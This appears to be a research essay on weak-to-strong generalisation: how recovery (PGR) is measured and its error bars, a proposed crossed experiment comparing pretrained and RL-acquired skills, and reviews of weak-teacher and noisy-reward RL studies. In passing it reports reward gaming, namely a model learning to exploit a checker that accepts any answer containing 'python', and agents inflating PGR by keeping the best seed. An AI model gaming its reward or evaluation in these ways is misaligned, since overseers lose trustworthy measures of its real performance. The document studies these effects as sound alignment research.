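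The scale used to measure performance can change which skill has the higher PGR. Burns and colleagues calculated PGR from accuracy, while EleutherAI used the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose that the supervisor, student and ceiling score 80%, 90% and 98% on an easy skill, and 50%, 65% and 80% on a hard one. In accuracy, the PGR is 0.56 on the easy skill and 0.50 on the hard one. In log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which stretches differences near 100%, the values are 0.32 and 0.45, so the hard skill has the higher PGR. If two skills share the same weak score and the same ceiling, no change of scale can reverse their order, which is a good reason to match both scores instead of relying on PGR to correct for the differences.

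The ceiling should also go through the same training as the student in every respect except the labels. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), students learned to predict preferences on one kind of data and were tested on another. After plain training on weak labels, they scored on average 6.37 points below a model trained on correct labels from the test's domain. But a model trained on correct labels from the students' domain also fell 5.22 points short, so the weak labels account for only 1.15 points. Similarly, if the weak labels cover easy problems and the test covers hard ones, the ceiling should train on the same easy problems with correct labels. Otherwise, the loss caused by the change in difficulty will be attributed to the weak labels.

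Burns and colleagues followed this rule when they gave both their reward-model students and the ceiling an extra round of training on unlabelled conversations. PGR still improved by roughly 10–20%. PGR also depends on when training stops. On their language tasks, using correct labels to choose the best stopping point raised PGR by 15 percentage points over the end of training. A comparison between skills should therefore fix one stopping rule in advance, and the rule should not use correct labels.

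### How many test items a comparison needs

A small change in any of the three scores changes the PGR by approximately

$$\Delta\text{PGR} \approx \frac{\Delta S - \text{PGR}\,\Delta C - (1-\text{PGR})\,\Delta W}{C - W}$$

If the errors in the three scores are independent, their variances add, which gives

$$\text{var}(\text{PGR}) \approx \frac{\text{var}(S) + \text{PGR}^2\,\text{var}(C) + (1-\text{PGR})^2\,\text{var}(W)}{(C-W)^2}$$

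Suppose a test has 1,000 items, all three accuracies are near 0.7, the gap is 0.20 and the PGR is 0.5. Each score has a variance of about 0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000, or 0.00021. The numerator is 0.00021 × (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.000315. Dividing by the squared gap, 0.04, gives 0.0079, and the square root of that is the standard error, about 0.09. The difference between two skills measured this way has a standard error √2 times larger, or about 0.13. So if measured recovery were 0.6 on a pretrained skill and 0.4 on an RL-acquired one, the difference could easily be due to chance.

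The gap matters more than anything else in the formula:

| Gap between ceiling and weak supervisor | Standard error of one PGR | Standard error of the difference between two skills |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

With a gap of 0.20, an experiment needs about 12,000 test items per skill to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.10. Replacing *W* with $S_0$ in the same formula gives the standard error of *R*. In the earlier example, where *R* was 0.14, its standard error with 1,000 test items would also be about 0.14, so the experimenter could not tell whether the labels had helped.

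Independence is usually a cautious assumption, because the three models normally answer the same items and tend to fail on the same ones. A more exact method scores each model 1 or 0 on every item *i* and computes

$$e_i = s_i - \text{PGR}\,c_i - (1-\text{PGR})\,w_i$$

The standard error of the PGR is then the standard deviation of $e_i$ divided by $\sqrt{n}\,(C-W)$, where *n* is the number of items.

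Published error bars on PGR can be too narrow. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports one student's accuracy as 0.775 ± 0.009 and its PGR as 0.421 ± 0.042, with a ceiling of 0.898. Those figures imply a gap of about 0.21 between the supervisor and the ceiling, and 0.009 divided by that gap is 0.042. The PGR error bar therefore accounts only for uncertainty in the student's score. If the supervisor's score and the ceiling were each uncertain by 0.009 as well, the PGR error bar would be about 0.052.

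Adding test items does not reduce variation between training runs. Experimenters need to train with several random seeds and report every run. The agents that Wen and colleagues studied sometimes tried many seeds, kept the best model and used it to train the next generation, which can raise the PGR without improving the method.

Skills also differ from one another, so a general conclusion about RL-acquired skills requires testing many of them. EleutherAI found that an extra training term helped on 16 of 21 datasets, but a paired test of the average effect gave *p* = 0.135. Comparing one pretrained skill with one RL-acquired skill would be a case study, however precise the measurements.

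### Leaving the student room to reason

A model that learned maths or programming through RL usually works by writing out a long chain of reasoning. It does a limited amount of computation for each token, but it can do more by writing down intermediate results and using them in later steps. Many weak-to-strong experiments don't allow this. For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues replaced the last layer of each model with one that has just two outputs, for the labels 0 and 1, so the student had to choose a label without writing out any reasoning. This probably matters little for recognising whether a review is positive. But if a skill works through long reasoning, training and testing on labels alone could hide it.

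The best evidence for this comes from *What Can't Jev Decide?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that choose among given options without writing anything first. It applied the same training recipe to base versions of Qwen3.5 and to later versions that had learned to reason before answering. On real decision tasks, the two 4-billion-parameter models scored 87.2% and 87.4%, and the two 9-billion-parameter models both scored 90.1%. The versions that had learned to reason did worse on questions about which projects a person belonged to after a series of changes recorded in a log, by 20 points at the smaller size and 5 at the larger. A different Qwen model scored 77% on such questions when it had to answer at once and 96% when it could write out its steps.

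Changing the task to judging doesn't avoid the problem. According to the theory in *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), some steps in a chain of reasoning hide work that must be done in sequence, and a grader that reads the chain in one pass can't check such a step without redoing that work.

The choice of ceiling can make the PGR too high or too low. Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 68% when it answers without reasoning, and the ceiling is 70% without reasoning and 90% with it. The PGR is 0.80 against the lower ceiling and 0.27 against the higher one. The first figure is too high because the lower ceiling leaves out the 20 points the model gains by reasoning, and the second is too low because it attributes a loss caused by the answer format to the weak labels.

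Asking a model not to reason does not reliably prevent it. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29 open-weight models told to show no working still answered at length a third of the time. For the most accurate of the study's 36 models, reasoning added 2.7 points over answers it was asked to keep short, but 16.0 points over answers that the experimenters began for it and cut off after a few words. If an RL-trained student reasons without being asked more often than the student it is compared with, it has an advantage that the experimenter may not notice.

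Training on labels alone can also damage a model's reasoning. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation, and scored it on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives both decisions equal weight. Training on the decision alone raised the model's score from 0.096 to 0.620 when it answered at once, but lowered it from 0.536 to 0.367 when it reasoned first. An experimenter who tested only one mode would reach opposite conclusions depending on which one they chose. But after similar training, the larger Qwen3-30B improved with reasoning on, from 0.494 to 0.562.

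One remedy is to let the student reason first and train it only on its final label. Mendi and Bent tried this, and the model went on reasoning in about 99% of cases. But they trained only on examples where its reasoning had already reached the correct decision, and its performance did not improve. The equivalent with weak labels is to keep only the examples where the student's reasoning reaches the supervisor's label. If the student is right 66% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the supervisor 70%, and their errors are independent, then 82% of the remaining labels are correct. The filter raises label accuracy more for a student that started out better, so two skills with different starting scores would no longer receive equally weak supervision.

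A second remedy is to let the student reason freely and reward it for agreeing with the weak label. The ceiling model is rewarded in the same way for agreeing with the correct label. This method takes more computation but avoids the filter, and it seems fairer for skills that depend on long reasoning.

Some gains from RL don't depend on written reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) covers tasks where the reasoning had little influence on the answer and gave a reader little basis for checking it. Models trained on these tasks without reasoning improved about as much as models trained with it, and final accuracy differed by around 5 points on average. Before choosing a format, an experimenter can score the RL-trained model with reasoning and with a forced immediate answer. Plain labels are fair if the two scores are close, but if they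 are far apart, the students need room to reason on both skills, under the same token limit.

### A proposal for a crossed experiment

Even careful matching leaves differences between natural skills. Skills learned through RL are likely to be harder and more recent, and to need longer solutions. A crossed experiment would remove most of these differences by teaching the same skill through both pretraining and RL. The design proposed below is based on synthetic tasks like those of Abdulsalam and colleagues, and no one appears to have run it.

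1. Invent two skills, A and B, such as finding shortcuts in two rewriting systems with unrelated symbols and rules. Pretrain one model on the single steps of both systems, along with other text.
2. Make two copies of the model. Copy 1 continues pretraining on text that displays full solutions for A, and then learns B through outcome-based RL. Copy 2 learns B from text and A through RL.
3. Before the RL stage, check with 1,024 attempts per problem that each copy lacks the skill it is about to learn. Continue training until the two copies solve A equally often and B equally often.
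4. Train a small model to judge solutions, and use it to label one set of examples for each skill. Choose its accuracy so that it falls equally far below the ceiling on A and on B.
5. For each copy and each skill, measure $S_0$, then train one student on the weak labels and one on correct labels. Keep the answer format, token limit, number of examples and stopping rule the same throughout, and repeat the whole procedure with several random seeds.

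Both copies receive the same weak labels for each skill, so they are trained on the same errors. Two supervisors that are both right 70% of the time could make different errors, which may affect how well students learn from them. Initial experiments by Burns and colleagues suggest that students generalise better when the supervisor's errors are hard to imitate.

The text should show the procedures that RL tends to find. Otherwise copies 1 and 2 might learn different ways of solving A, and the comparison would not separate the effect of how they learned from the effect of what they learned. A preliminary RL run could supply the solutions for this text. A third copy that learns only the single steps would show how much of the judging task the labels alone can teach.

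Some invented results show why the crossing matters:

| Recovered share | Copy 1 | Copy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Skill A | 0.60 (learned from text) | 0.50 (learned through RL) |
| Skill B | 0.35 (learned through RL) | 0.45 (learned from text) |

An experimenter who had only copy 1 would see recovery fall from 0.60 on the pretrained skill to 0.35 on the RL-acquired one. With only copy 2, recovery would look slightly better on the RL-acquired skill. Comparing each skill with itself gives a difference of 0.10 both times. The general formula, where *R* can be either measure of recovery, is

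$$D = \frac{(R_{A,\text{text}} - R_{A,\text{RL}}) + (R_{B,\text{text}} - R_{B,\text{RL}})}{2}$$

In this example, recovery is 0.15 higher on A than on B regardless of how the model learned them, and that difference cancels out. Any general advantage of one copy over the other would also cancel out, because each copy contributes one positive term and one negative term.

Under the earlier assumptions, *D* has the same standard error as a single PGR, about 0.09 with 1,000 test items per skill. A program can easily generate 20,000 synthetic items per skill, which would reduce the error to 0.02. Variation between training runs would then be the main source of uncertainty. The repeated runs should be feasible at a small scale, since the rewriting model that Abdulsalam and colleagues built has only 12 layers, and they ran their experiments on a machine with four H100 GPUs.

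If the two copies reach different ceilings on judging the same skill, that difference is itself a finding. A low ceiling on A in copy 2 would mean that RL taught the model to solve problems without giving it much basis for judging solutions. Weak labels could not cause this, and a PGR calculated from the low ceiling would hide it.

Comparing only two copies cannot separate the effect of RL from the effect of recency, since RL comes last in both. Adding two copies that go through RL first and then train on the displayed solutions would separate them. The experimenter also has to decide whether the text should include wrong answers with corrections, as ordinary text does. Including them makes the experiment more realistic but also teaches the model something about judging. Running versions with and without them would show whether training on good solutions is enough for high recovery.

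### Recovery against the base model's success rate

The graded version of the comparison uses the base model's success rate before RL instead of the two categories, so it can include the problems that the sorting rule leaves out. PGR isn't meaningful for a single problem, so the experimenter would group problems by base success rate, for example near 0.3%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 30%, and plot recovery in each group against the logarithm of the rate.

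Because luck affects the measured rates, evaluators should use one batch of attempts to group the problems and a fresh batch to estimate each group's rate. If each group has 1,000 test items and a standard error of 0.09, the slope has a standard error of about 0.06 per tenfold change in the base rate. Recovery would have to change by about 0.11 per tenfold change to be distinguishable from chance.

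On natural tasks, the slope of recovery against the base model's success rate would be hard to interpret. When the base model rarely solves a problem, the weak supervisor usually does worse on it too, the ceiling is lower and the solutions are longer, and any of these could lower recovery. Synthetic tasks offer a way around this, because the experimenter can pretrain several copies of a model and vary how often the text shows each one full solutions for a single skill, from never to ten thousand times. The experimenter then uses RL to bring every copy to the same success rate and gives them all the same judging test with the same weak labels. The plot would show whether recovery declines steadily as the base model's successes become rarer, or drops only where the base model never succeeds.

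## How much of the gain from reinforcement learning weaker teachers recover

The closest published evidence comes from replacement tests, in which the student starts as a base model. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that small teachers can recover close to 94% of the gain from RL. That figure comes from one student, one teacher and one benchmark, and reaching it requires knowing the correct answers. Without the correct answers, students recovered between 6% and 96% of the gain, and the highest figures came from teachers that were already better than the untrained student.

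### Small teachers and larger students

The teachers are Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters that have already been through outcome-based RL on maths. Each one writes a solution, or "trace", for every problem in the harder part of the MATH training set, a collection of school competition problems. A larger Qwen2.5 base model then learns to imitate the traces. The ceiling is the same base model after RL of its own. "Reasoning gap recovered" (RGR) is simply the PGR for these scores:

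$$\text{RGR} = \frac{\text{student taught by traces} - \text{RL-trained teacher}}{\text{student after its own RL} - \text{RL-trained teacher}}$$

The smallest student, a maths-specialised model with 7 billion parameters, solves 60.2% of the MATH test problems before training and 80.2% after RL. The last column below gives *R*, the share of the available improvement that is recovered, measured from the student's own starting score.

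| Teacher | Teacher's score | Traces used | Student after training | RGR | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 32.2% | All | 52.0% | 0.41 | −0.41 |
| 0.5B | 32.2% | Correct answers only | 69.2% | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| 1.5B | 59.0% | All | 71.2% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 1.5B | 59.0% | Correct answers only | 79.0% | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The 94% figure is calculated from the bottom row as (79.0 − 59.0) / (80.2 − 59.0). Selecting the traces with correct answers requires the answer to every training problem, and anyone who has those answers could run true-reward RL instead. People supervising a superhuman model often won't have them, so 58% is the more relevant figure. With 500 test problems and one attempt at each, both figures have a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

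Correct answers also influence the students' training through the teachers. The teachers were trained by RL on MATH training problems, probably including many of the problems they later solved for the students, so their traces may be more accurate than their test scores suggest. Burns and colleagues avoided this by having the supervisor label examples it had not trained on.

Training on unfiltered traces from the smallest teacher lowered the student's score from 60.2% to 52.0%, yet the RGR is positive, at 0.41. Measured by *R*, the student lost 41% of what RL would have added.

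RGR is also as erratic as any other PGR when the gap is small. On MATH, a 14B teacher scores 80.6% and its 32B student's ceiling is 82.2%, a gap of eight problems out of 500. Two students that score 83.6% and 83.8% get RGRs of 1.88 and 2.00. On Minerva, the set of university-level questions, the same teacher scores 47.8%, above the ceiling of 46.7%, which makes the denominator negative. The student taught with all the traces scores 45.6%, below both the teacher and the ceiling, but gets an RGR of 2.00. The student taught only with correct traces scores even lower, at 44.9%, but gets a higher RGR of 2.67.

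The averages in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* are averages of such ratios over five benchmarks, so a few extreme values can dominate them. For the 7B student and the 1.5B teacher, the average RGR without a filter is 1.08, which suggests that the student beat its ceiling. In fact its average score was 45.6% and the ceiling's was 49.3%. Calculating *R* from the average scores avoids the problem:

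| Student | Teacher | Average RGR as published, all traces | *R*, all traces | *R*, correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B (maths) | 0.5B | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.59 |
| 7B (maths) | 1.5B | 1.08 | 0.80 | 1.08 |
| 14B | 1.5B | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| 14B | 7B | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| 32B | 1.5B | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| 32B | 7B | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 32B | 14B | 1.35 | 0.96 | 1.01 |

For the 32B student, recovery without a filter rises from 0.31 to 0.96 as the teacher grows. But the 7B and 14B teachers average 50.5% and 54.7%, above the student's 38.9% before training, so they are weak only compared with the ceiling. A student that just matched the 14B teacher would have an *R* of 0.76. The 1.5B teacher averages 30.9%, below the starting averages of the 14B and 32B students, which recovered about a third of the RL gain with that teacher.

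Even a third may be too high, because the untrained student's score depends heavily on how it is run. Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RAST*, measured the same 32B base model at 68.6% on MATH, while Yuan, Xiao and colleagues measured it at 60.4%. One difference is that Ouyang and colleagues always took the base model's most likely next token instead of sampling. The 1.5B teacher's unfiltered traces brought the 32B student to 70.2% on MATH, which recovers 45% of the RL gain if the student started at 60.4%, but 12% if it started at 68.6%.

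### Choosing solutions without the answers

The filter made a large difference with the weakest teachers, so it matters whether experimenters can select good traces without knowing the answers. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) reports an early attempt to do this, using models that are now well out of date. Its Llama 2 student learned school math word problems (GSM8K) from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model that solved 25% of them. Imitating everything the teacher wrote brought the student to only 29%. On the harder MATH problems, the student scored 10.0% after full imitation, below the teacher's 11.6%.

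The researchers then had the student solve each training problem itself, with four of the teacher's solutions in the prompt as examples. They kept a problem only if the student and the teacher reached the same final answer. Two different models are unlikely to make the same mistake on a question with many possible answers, so a shared answer is a fair sign of correctness. Training on the selected solutions brought the student to 60% on GSM8K.

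The student could get most of that improvement without any training. It scored 56% with the four examples in its prompt, so selection added less than 4 points, while imitating everything lowered its score by 27 points. A further stage trained the student to prefer its most frequent answer over conflicting ones, which raised the GSM8K score to about 64%. On MATH, one version of the method helped slightly and another undid most of the earlier gain. The ceiling in these experiments was fine-tuning on correct written solutions, so we can't use them to calculate the share of an RL gain that was recovered.

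Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, extended the idea to agents, models that complete a task through a series of actions. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model first imitated expert demonstrations, then attempted each task several times in a simulated shop, science laboratory or household. The researchers merged its attempts into a tree that branches wherever two diverge, searched the tree for the best-scoring path, and trained a 13-billion-parameter model to imitate that path.

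Ye and colleagues' average rewards give a PGR of 0.88 in the shop, 1.08 in the laboratory and 0.89 in the household. However, the weak model only supplied the attempts. The simulated environment scored each one on its true outcome, and the search used those scores to choose the path, much as in the filtered maths experiments. The ceiling again came from expert demonstrations, not outcome-based RL. The results show that a weaker model's failures can be useful when someone can tell where they went wrong, which differs from having only the weaker model's judgment.

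### What the student gets from a trace

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues also tried teachers that had not been through RL, and found that making them bigger barely helped. Even without RL, the 32B model scores higher than the RL-trained 1.5B model, with 60.4% against 59.0% on MATH and 42.5% against 27.5% on AMC, a set of 40 competition questions. But the 7B student reached 71.2% on MATH by imitating the 1.5B model and only 67.2% by imitating the 32B model. On AMC, it reached 52.5% with the 1.5B teacher and 40.0% with the 32B teacher, the same score it had before any training.

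The student also improved when trained only on traces that ended in a wrong answer. With the 1.5B teacher's failed attempts, it reached 70.2% on MATH, a point below the result with all traces. Its average over the five benchmarks rose from 30.7% to 43.8%, compared with 45.6% for all traces and 50.8% for correct traces only. (The paper's text describes failed attempts as better than the full set, but the scores it reports for them are slightly lower.) The 14B and 32B students also gained a great deal from failed attempts.

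One published example helps explain why. The problem is to count the nested sequences of subsets of a certain kind and give the last digit of the count. The 1.5B teacher correctly reduces this to the last digit of $2^{10} + 3^{10} + \dots + 11^{10}$, but while working through the ten terms it writes that $5^{10}$ ends in 0 instead of 5. Its final answer is wrong, but nearly everything a student could learn from the solution is right. The untrained student guesses a much simpler formula and writes a few lines of code to evaluate it. After training on the teacher's traces, it sets the problem out as the teacher does, without making the arithmetic error.

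One interpretation is that the student could already do the mathematics, and the traces taught it to write out a full argument before answering. The gains from training on failed attempts fit this, since the student can hardly have learned correct answers from them. Its scores on GPQA, a science test with four options per question, fit too. Before training it scored 14%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Training on traces that contain only maths raised its score to 32%. Training also made its answers longer. On AMC, the untrained 32B student wrote about 600 tokens per answer, compared with about 1,120 for its RL-trained version and about 1,370 for the student taught by the 1.5B model.

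If this interpretation is correct, the experiment measured recovery on pretrained skills, and we could infer little from the high recovery about skills that RL creates. The interpretation is consistent with earlier work on base models from the same family, which found that RL mostly increases how often the models reach solutions they already produced occasionally.

The second interpretation is that RL taught the teachers something and the students learned it from their traces. This would explain why a small RL-trained model makes a better teacher than a model 21 times its size without RL. In that case, the students' gains depended indirectly on the true rewards used to train the teachers. People supervising a superhuman model could not pass on a skill they had never acquired themselves.

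Both could be partly true. RL may have taught the small model a careful way of working that the larger student, which knows more, could use more effectively. Applying the sorting rule to the problems the taught student solves would help separate the two, which benchmark averages can't do.

A useful control would be a teacher that writes equally long and orderly solutions but hasn't been through RL. The paper's closest comparison is LIMO, a published set of high-quality worked solutions, which brought the 7B student to 70.4% on MATH, about the same as the 1.5B teacher's unfiltered traces. That slightly favours the first interpretation, since very different sources produced similar gains. But across all five benchmarks LIMO scored lower than the teacher's traces, 40.0% against 45.6%, and the two sets of solutions differ in more than style.

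### Passing on only what RL changed

Several newer methods separate what RL taught the teacher from everything else about it. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, start with a small model before and after RL. At each point in a text, they compare the probabilities that the two versions give to a possible next token *v*:

$$r(v) = \log p_{\text{after RL}}(v) - \log p_{\text{before RL}}(v)$$

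If RL raised the small model's probability of writing "wait" from 2% to 8%, then *r* is ln 4, or about 1.39. If it halved the probability of some other token, *r* is about −0.69. The larger student writes its own solutions and trains with *r* as the reward for each token, while a penalty keeps it close to its original behaviour. This training uses neither the small model's answers nor the correct answers.

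The method has a theoretical basis. When RL maximises a reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best possible model gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log \frac{p_{\text{after RL}}}{p_{\text{before RL}}} = \frac{\text{reward}}{\beta} - \text{constant}$$

where the constant is the same for all responses to a given problem. So if training worked perfectly, the two versions of the small model would between them contain a copy of the true reward. In practice the copy covers only what the small model managed to learn.

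The transferred reward improved students that were already better than the teacher. RL raised the 1.5B teacher from 28.5% to 51.3% on the 2024 AIME. The transferred reward then raised a 7B student from 56.7% to 63.1% and a 4B Qwen3 student from 72.5% to 77.6%. In a separate run, a 4B student that learned from a 1.7B model's RL matched the 63.5% it reached on the 2025 AIME through direct RL. If that result is typical, this kind of transfer can recover nearly all of the gain from a short RL run.

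Plain imitation of the same teacher, with the 7B student trained to match the RL-trained model's probabilities token by token, lowered the student's score from 56.7% to roughly 50%, about the teacher's own level. The student had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so its skill came indirectly from RL. The drop is still only weak evidence that skills from RL are more easily lost under a weak teacher than pretrained ones, because matching a teacher's full probabilities passes on its errors and uncertainty in far more detail than weak labels would. A student might lose a pretrained skill in the same way.

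Ouyang and colleagues use the same difference without training the student. They add the small model's RL-induced change to the large base model's raw token scores as the large model writes. They measure recovery from the base model's own score, as *R* does. For the 32B model on MATH, recovery was 0.40 with a 1.5B source, 0.82 with a 7B source and 0.95 with a 14B source. On the 2024 AIME, where the base model scored 3.3%, the same sources gave 0.38, 0.54 and 0.62.

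The results are too noisy to show how recovery depends on the base model's success rate. The AIME has only 30 questions, so the base model's score of 3.3% is one correct answer. A pessimist would expect lower recovery where the base model rarely succeeds, but this pattern reversed for a 14B student with a 7B source, with an *R* of 1.23 on the AIME and 0.94 on MATH.

Ouyang and colleagues believe that RL activates abilities the base model already has. They fed 50 solutions by the RL-trained 32B model to its base model and found that the base model's top choice for the next token matched the solution more than 95% of the time. The mismatches tended to occur where the RL-trained model checked its work, backtracked or tried another approach. This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most tokens in any mathematical text are easy to predict from what came before. In a solution of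 1,000 tokens, 95% agreement leaves 50 mismatches, and a few of those may decide whether the solution works. A comparison with solutions that the base model could never have found would be more informative.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, show how much the student's gain depends on the teacher's RL. Their student, Qwen3-8B with its long reasoning switched off, averaged 17.0% on four competition maths benchmarks. They trained it towards its own predictions plus the change that RL had made to a 4B model's predictions, which raised its average to 51.8%. When they replaced the RL change with the difference between the predictions of a 4B and a 0.6B model, neither of which they had trained further, the student reached only 23.0%.

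The students that only imitated the RL-trained 4B model scored 45.7% or 46.5%, depending on the method. They came close to the teacher's 48.8% but didn't pass it, unlike most of the students in the 2025 experiments. This may be because the student's own knowledge helped less on the harder problems, or because the two models are closer in size. Yu and colleagues give no score for an 8B student after its own RL, so the share of the RL gain that the students recovered is unknown. The 8B student may already have had the skill in the mode that the experimenters switched off, since Qwen3 models of this size learned partly from a much larger one.

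In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026), the student trains through RL with true rewards, and the change in the small teacher model only strengthens part of each update. Students reached the teacher's level with 33–67% fewer updates than ordinary RL needed, but the method wouldn't help anyone who lacked the true reward.

### The comparison that is still missing

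A limited search found no study in which a student receives weak labels after its own outcome-based RL, and none that compares recovery on skills learned in pretraining with recovery on skills learned through RL. The studies above differ in what the student could do at the start and in how correct answers reached it, and both differences matter for this question.

| Study | Student at the start | How correct answers enter | Ceiling |
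|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan, Xiao and colleagues | Base model | Teacher's RL, and the filter where used | Same model after RL |
| *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* | Base model | Teacher's earlier fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on correct solutions |
| Ye and colleagues | Model without outcome-based RL | Expert demonstrations, and a score for every attempt | Training on expert demonstrations |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Base model | Teacher's RL | Same model after RL |
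| Feng and colleagues | Model that already reasons at length, or could | Teacher's RL | Direct RL, in some runs |
| Yu and colleagues | Model with its long reasoning switched off | Teacher's RL | None |

In the studies that measure recovery against RL, the teacher had already been through RL with true rewards on the same kind of problem. To imitate human supervisors fairly, a study would need teachers that are weaker than the student and have never had access to those rewards. The closest result comes from training the 7B student on traces from the 32B model that had not been through RL. This recovered 35% of the RL gain on MATH and none on AMC, but that teacher was no weaker than the student.

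The models for a first elicitation test are already public, including the RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5 that Yuan, Xiao and colleagues used, which range from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the matching base models. Researchers could train the RL-trained 32B model to judge solutions, using labels from a small model that has not been through RL, and train its base model the same way as a control. The main obstacle is again that few ordinary maths problems count as RL-acquired.

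## What happens when the rewards themselves are weak

A weak supervisor can also score the student's own attempts instead of writing solutions for it to imitate. People would probably supervise a superhuman model this way, because judging an answer is often easier than producing one. Most published experiments replace correct rewards with flawed ones and measure how much the model still improves. Some models improve nearly as much with badly wrong rewards as with correct ones, while others barely improve or get worse. Pretraining seems to account for much of the difference.

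### How scoring errors affect training

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method behind R1-Zero, which strengthens attempts that score above their group's average and weakens the rest. Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two are correct. With a perfect checker the average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Now suppose the checker makes a random mistake on 30% of attempts. A correct attempt earns 0.7 on average, a wrong one earns 0.3, and the group's average is 0.4. Correct attempts are now 0.3 above average and wrong ones 0.1 below. Training still pushes the right way, but with 40% of the strength. In general, random errors multiply the signal by

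$$J = 1 - P(\text{reward} \mid \text{wrong}) - P(\text{no reward} \mid \text{correct})$$

At *J* = 0 the rewards carry no information, and below 0 they favour wrong answers. (GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the size of the updates but not their direction.)

Errors that consistently favour one wrong answer do more harm than random errors, which tend to cancel out. Suppose the answer key is wrong, and of the student's eight attempts, three match the key and two are correct. The average reward is 0.375, so the three matching attempts are 0.625 above average and the other five, including the two correct ones, are 0.375 below. Training then makes the correct answer less likely, and does so again each time the question comes up. If no attempt matches the wrong key, every reward is zero and the student learns nothing from the question. The harm therefore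 depends on how often the student makes the same mistake as its supervisor.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) tested random errors by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and flipping some of an accurate checker's verdicts. Gupta and Joshi (2026) summarise the results in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies. The model solved 20.8% of problems after training with the accurate checker. At *J* = 0.3, it solved 16.0% when the checker mostly rejected correct programs and 14.6% when it mostly accepted wrong ones. The model learned nothing at *J* = 0 and collapsed when *J* was negative.

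*J* doesn't fully predict the results of training. In another study in the review, experimenters reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%. A model can also learn to trigger a checker's mistakes. In one arithmetic experiment, the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy was 0.6% instead of 85.6%. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) concludes that neither the overall error rate nor *J* reliably predicts the effect of such systematic errors.

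When a model acts as the judge, its accuracy can determine whether training helps. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were right at most 81% of the time lowered the student's score, while judges that were right at least 92% of the time raised it. In another study, the share of wrong answers that a judge caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers became stronger. Even if that judge accepted every correct answer, *J* would fall from 0.68 to 0.17. This is a problem for anyone supervising a superhuman model, but it would apply wherever the model's skills came from, so it doesn't favour either reading.

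### Gains from random and wrong rewards

In 2025 a surprising result suggested that some models need hardly any correct rewards. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with extra maths in its pretraining, using several kinds of reward. One was a coin toss that ignored the answer completely. Another rewarded only answers that matched a wrong answer key. The model solved 49.4% of MATH-500 before training, and every kind of reward raised its score:

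| Answers that earned a reward | Gain in points | Share of the true-reward gain | Share beyond a good prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The model's most common answer before training | 27.1 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Wrong answers | 24.1 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| A random half | 21.4 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 | 0.47 | −0.09 |

The last column uses a better-prompted model as the starting point. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code, and those answers were right more often than the others. Training with random or wrong rewards raised the share with code to about 90% or more. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points without any training, which is most of the gain from random rewards and slightly more than the gain from rewarding boxed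 answers.

The same rewards mostly failed with Llama and OLMo models, which either never wrote code in their answers or performed worse when they did. So the rewards helped when pretraining had taught the model a useful habit that it didn't use consistently.

It is still unclear how random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits. Under GRPO, they raise the probability of each answer as often as they lower it, so on average they should have no effect. Shao and colleagues suggested that the cause was clipping, which stops GRPO from changing a token's probability too much at once. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, while one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Over many updates, this could favour whatever the model already tends to write.

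*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) disputes that clipping explains the gains from random rewards. In their runs with the same model, they found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that its effect was at least 17 times smaller than the main training signal. The model often improved with clipping switched off. They argue that stronger models benefit because random rewards do less damage when most attempts are correct. If $n$ of $G$ attempts are correct, the expected damage is $n(G-n)/G$. However, this is the same for 2 correct attempts out of 16 as for 14, and limited damage does not explain why a model would improve at all. A further result in the paper distinguishes these two cases by the type of error that dominates, but it does not explain the improvement either.

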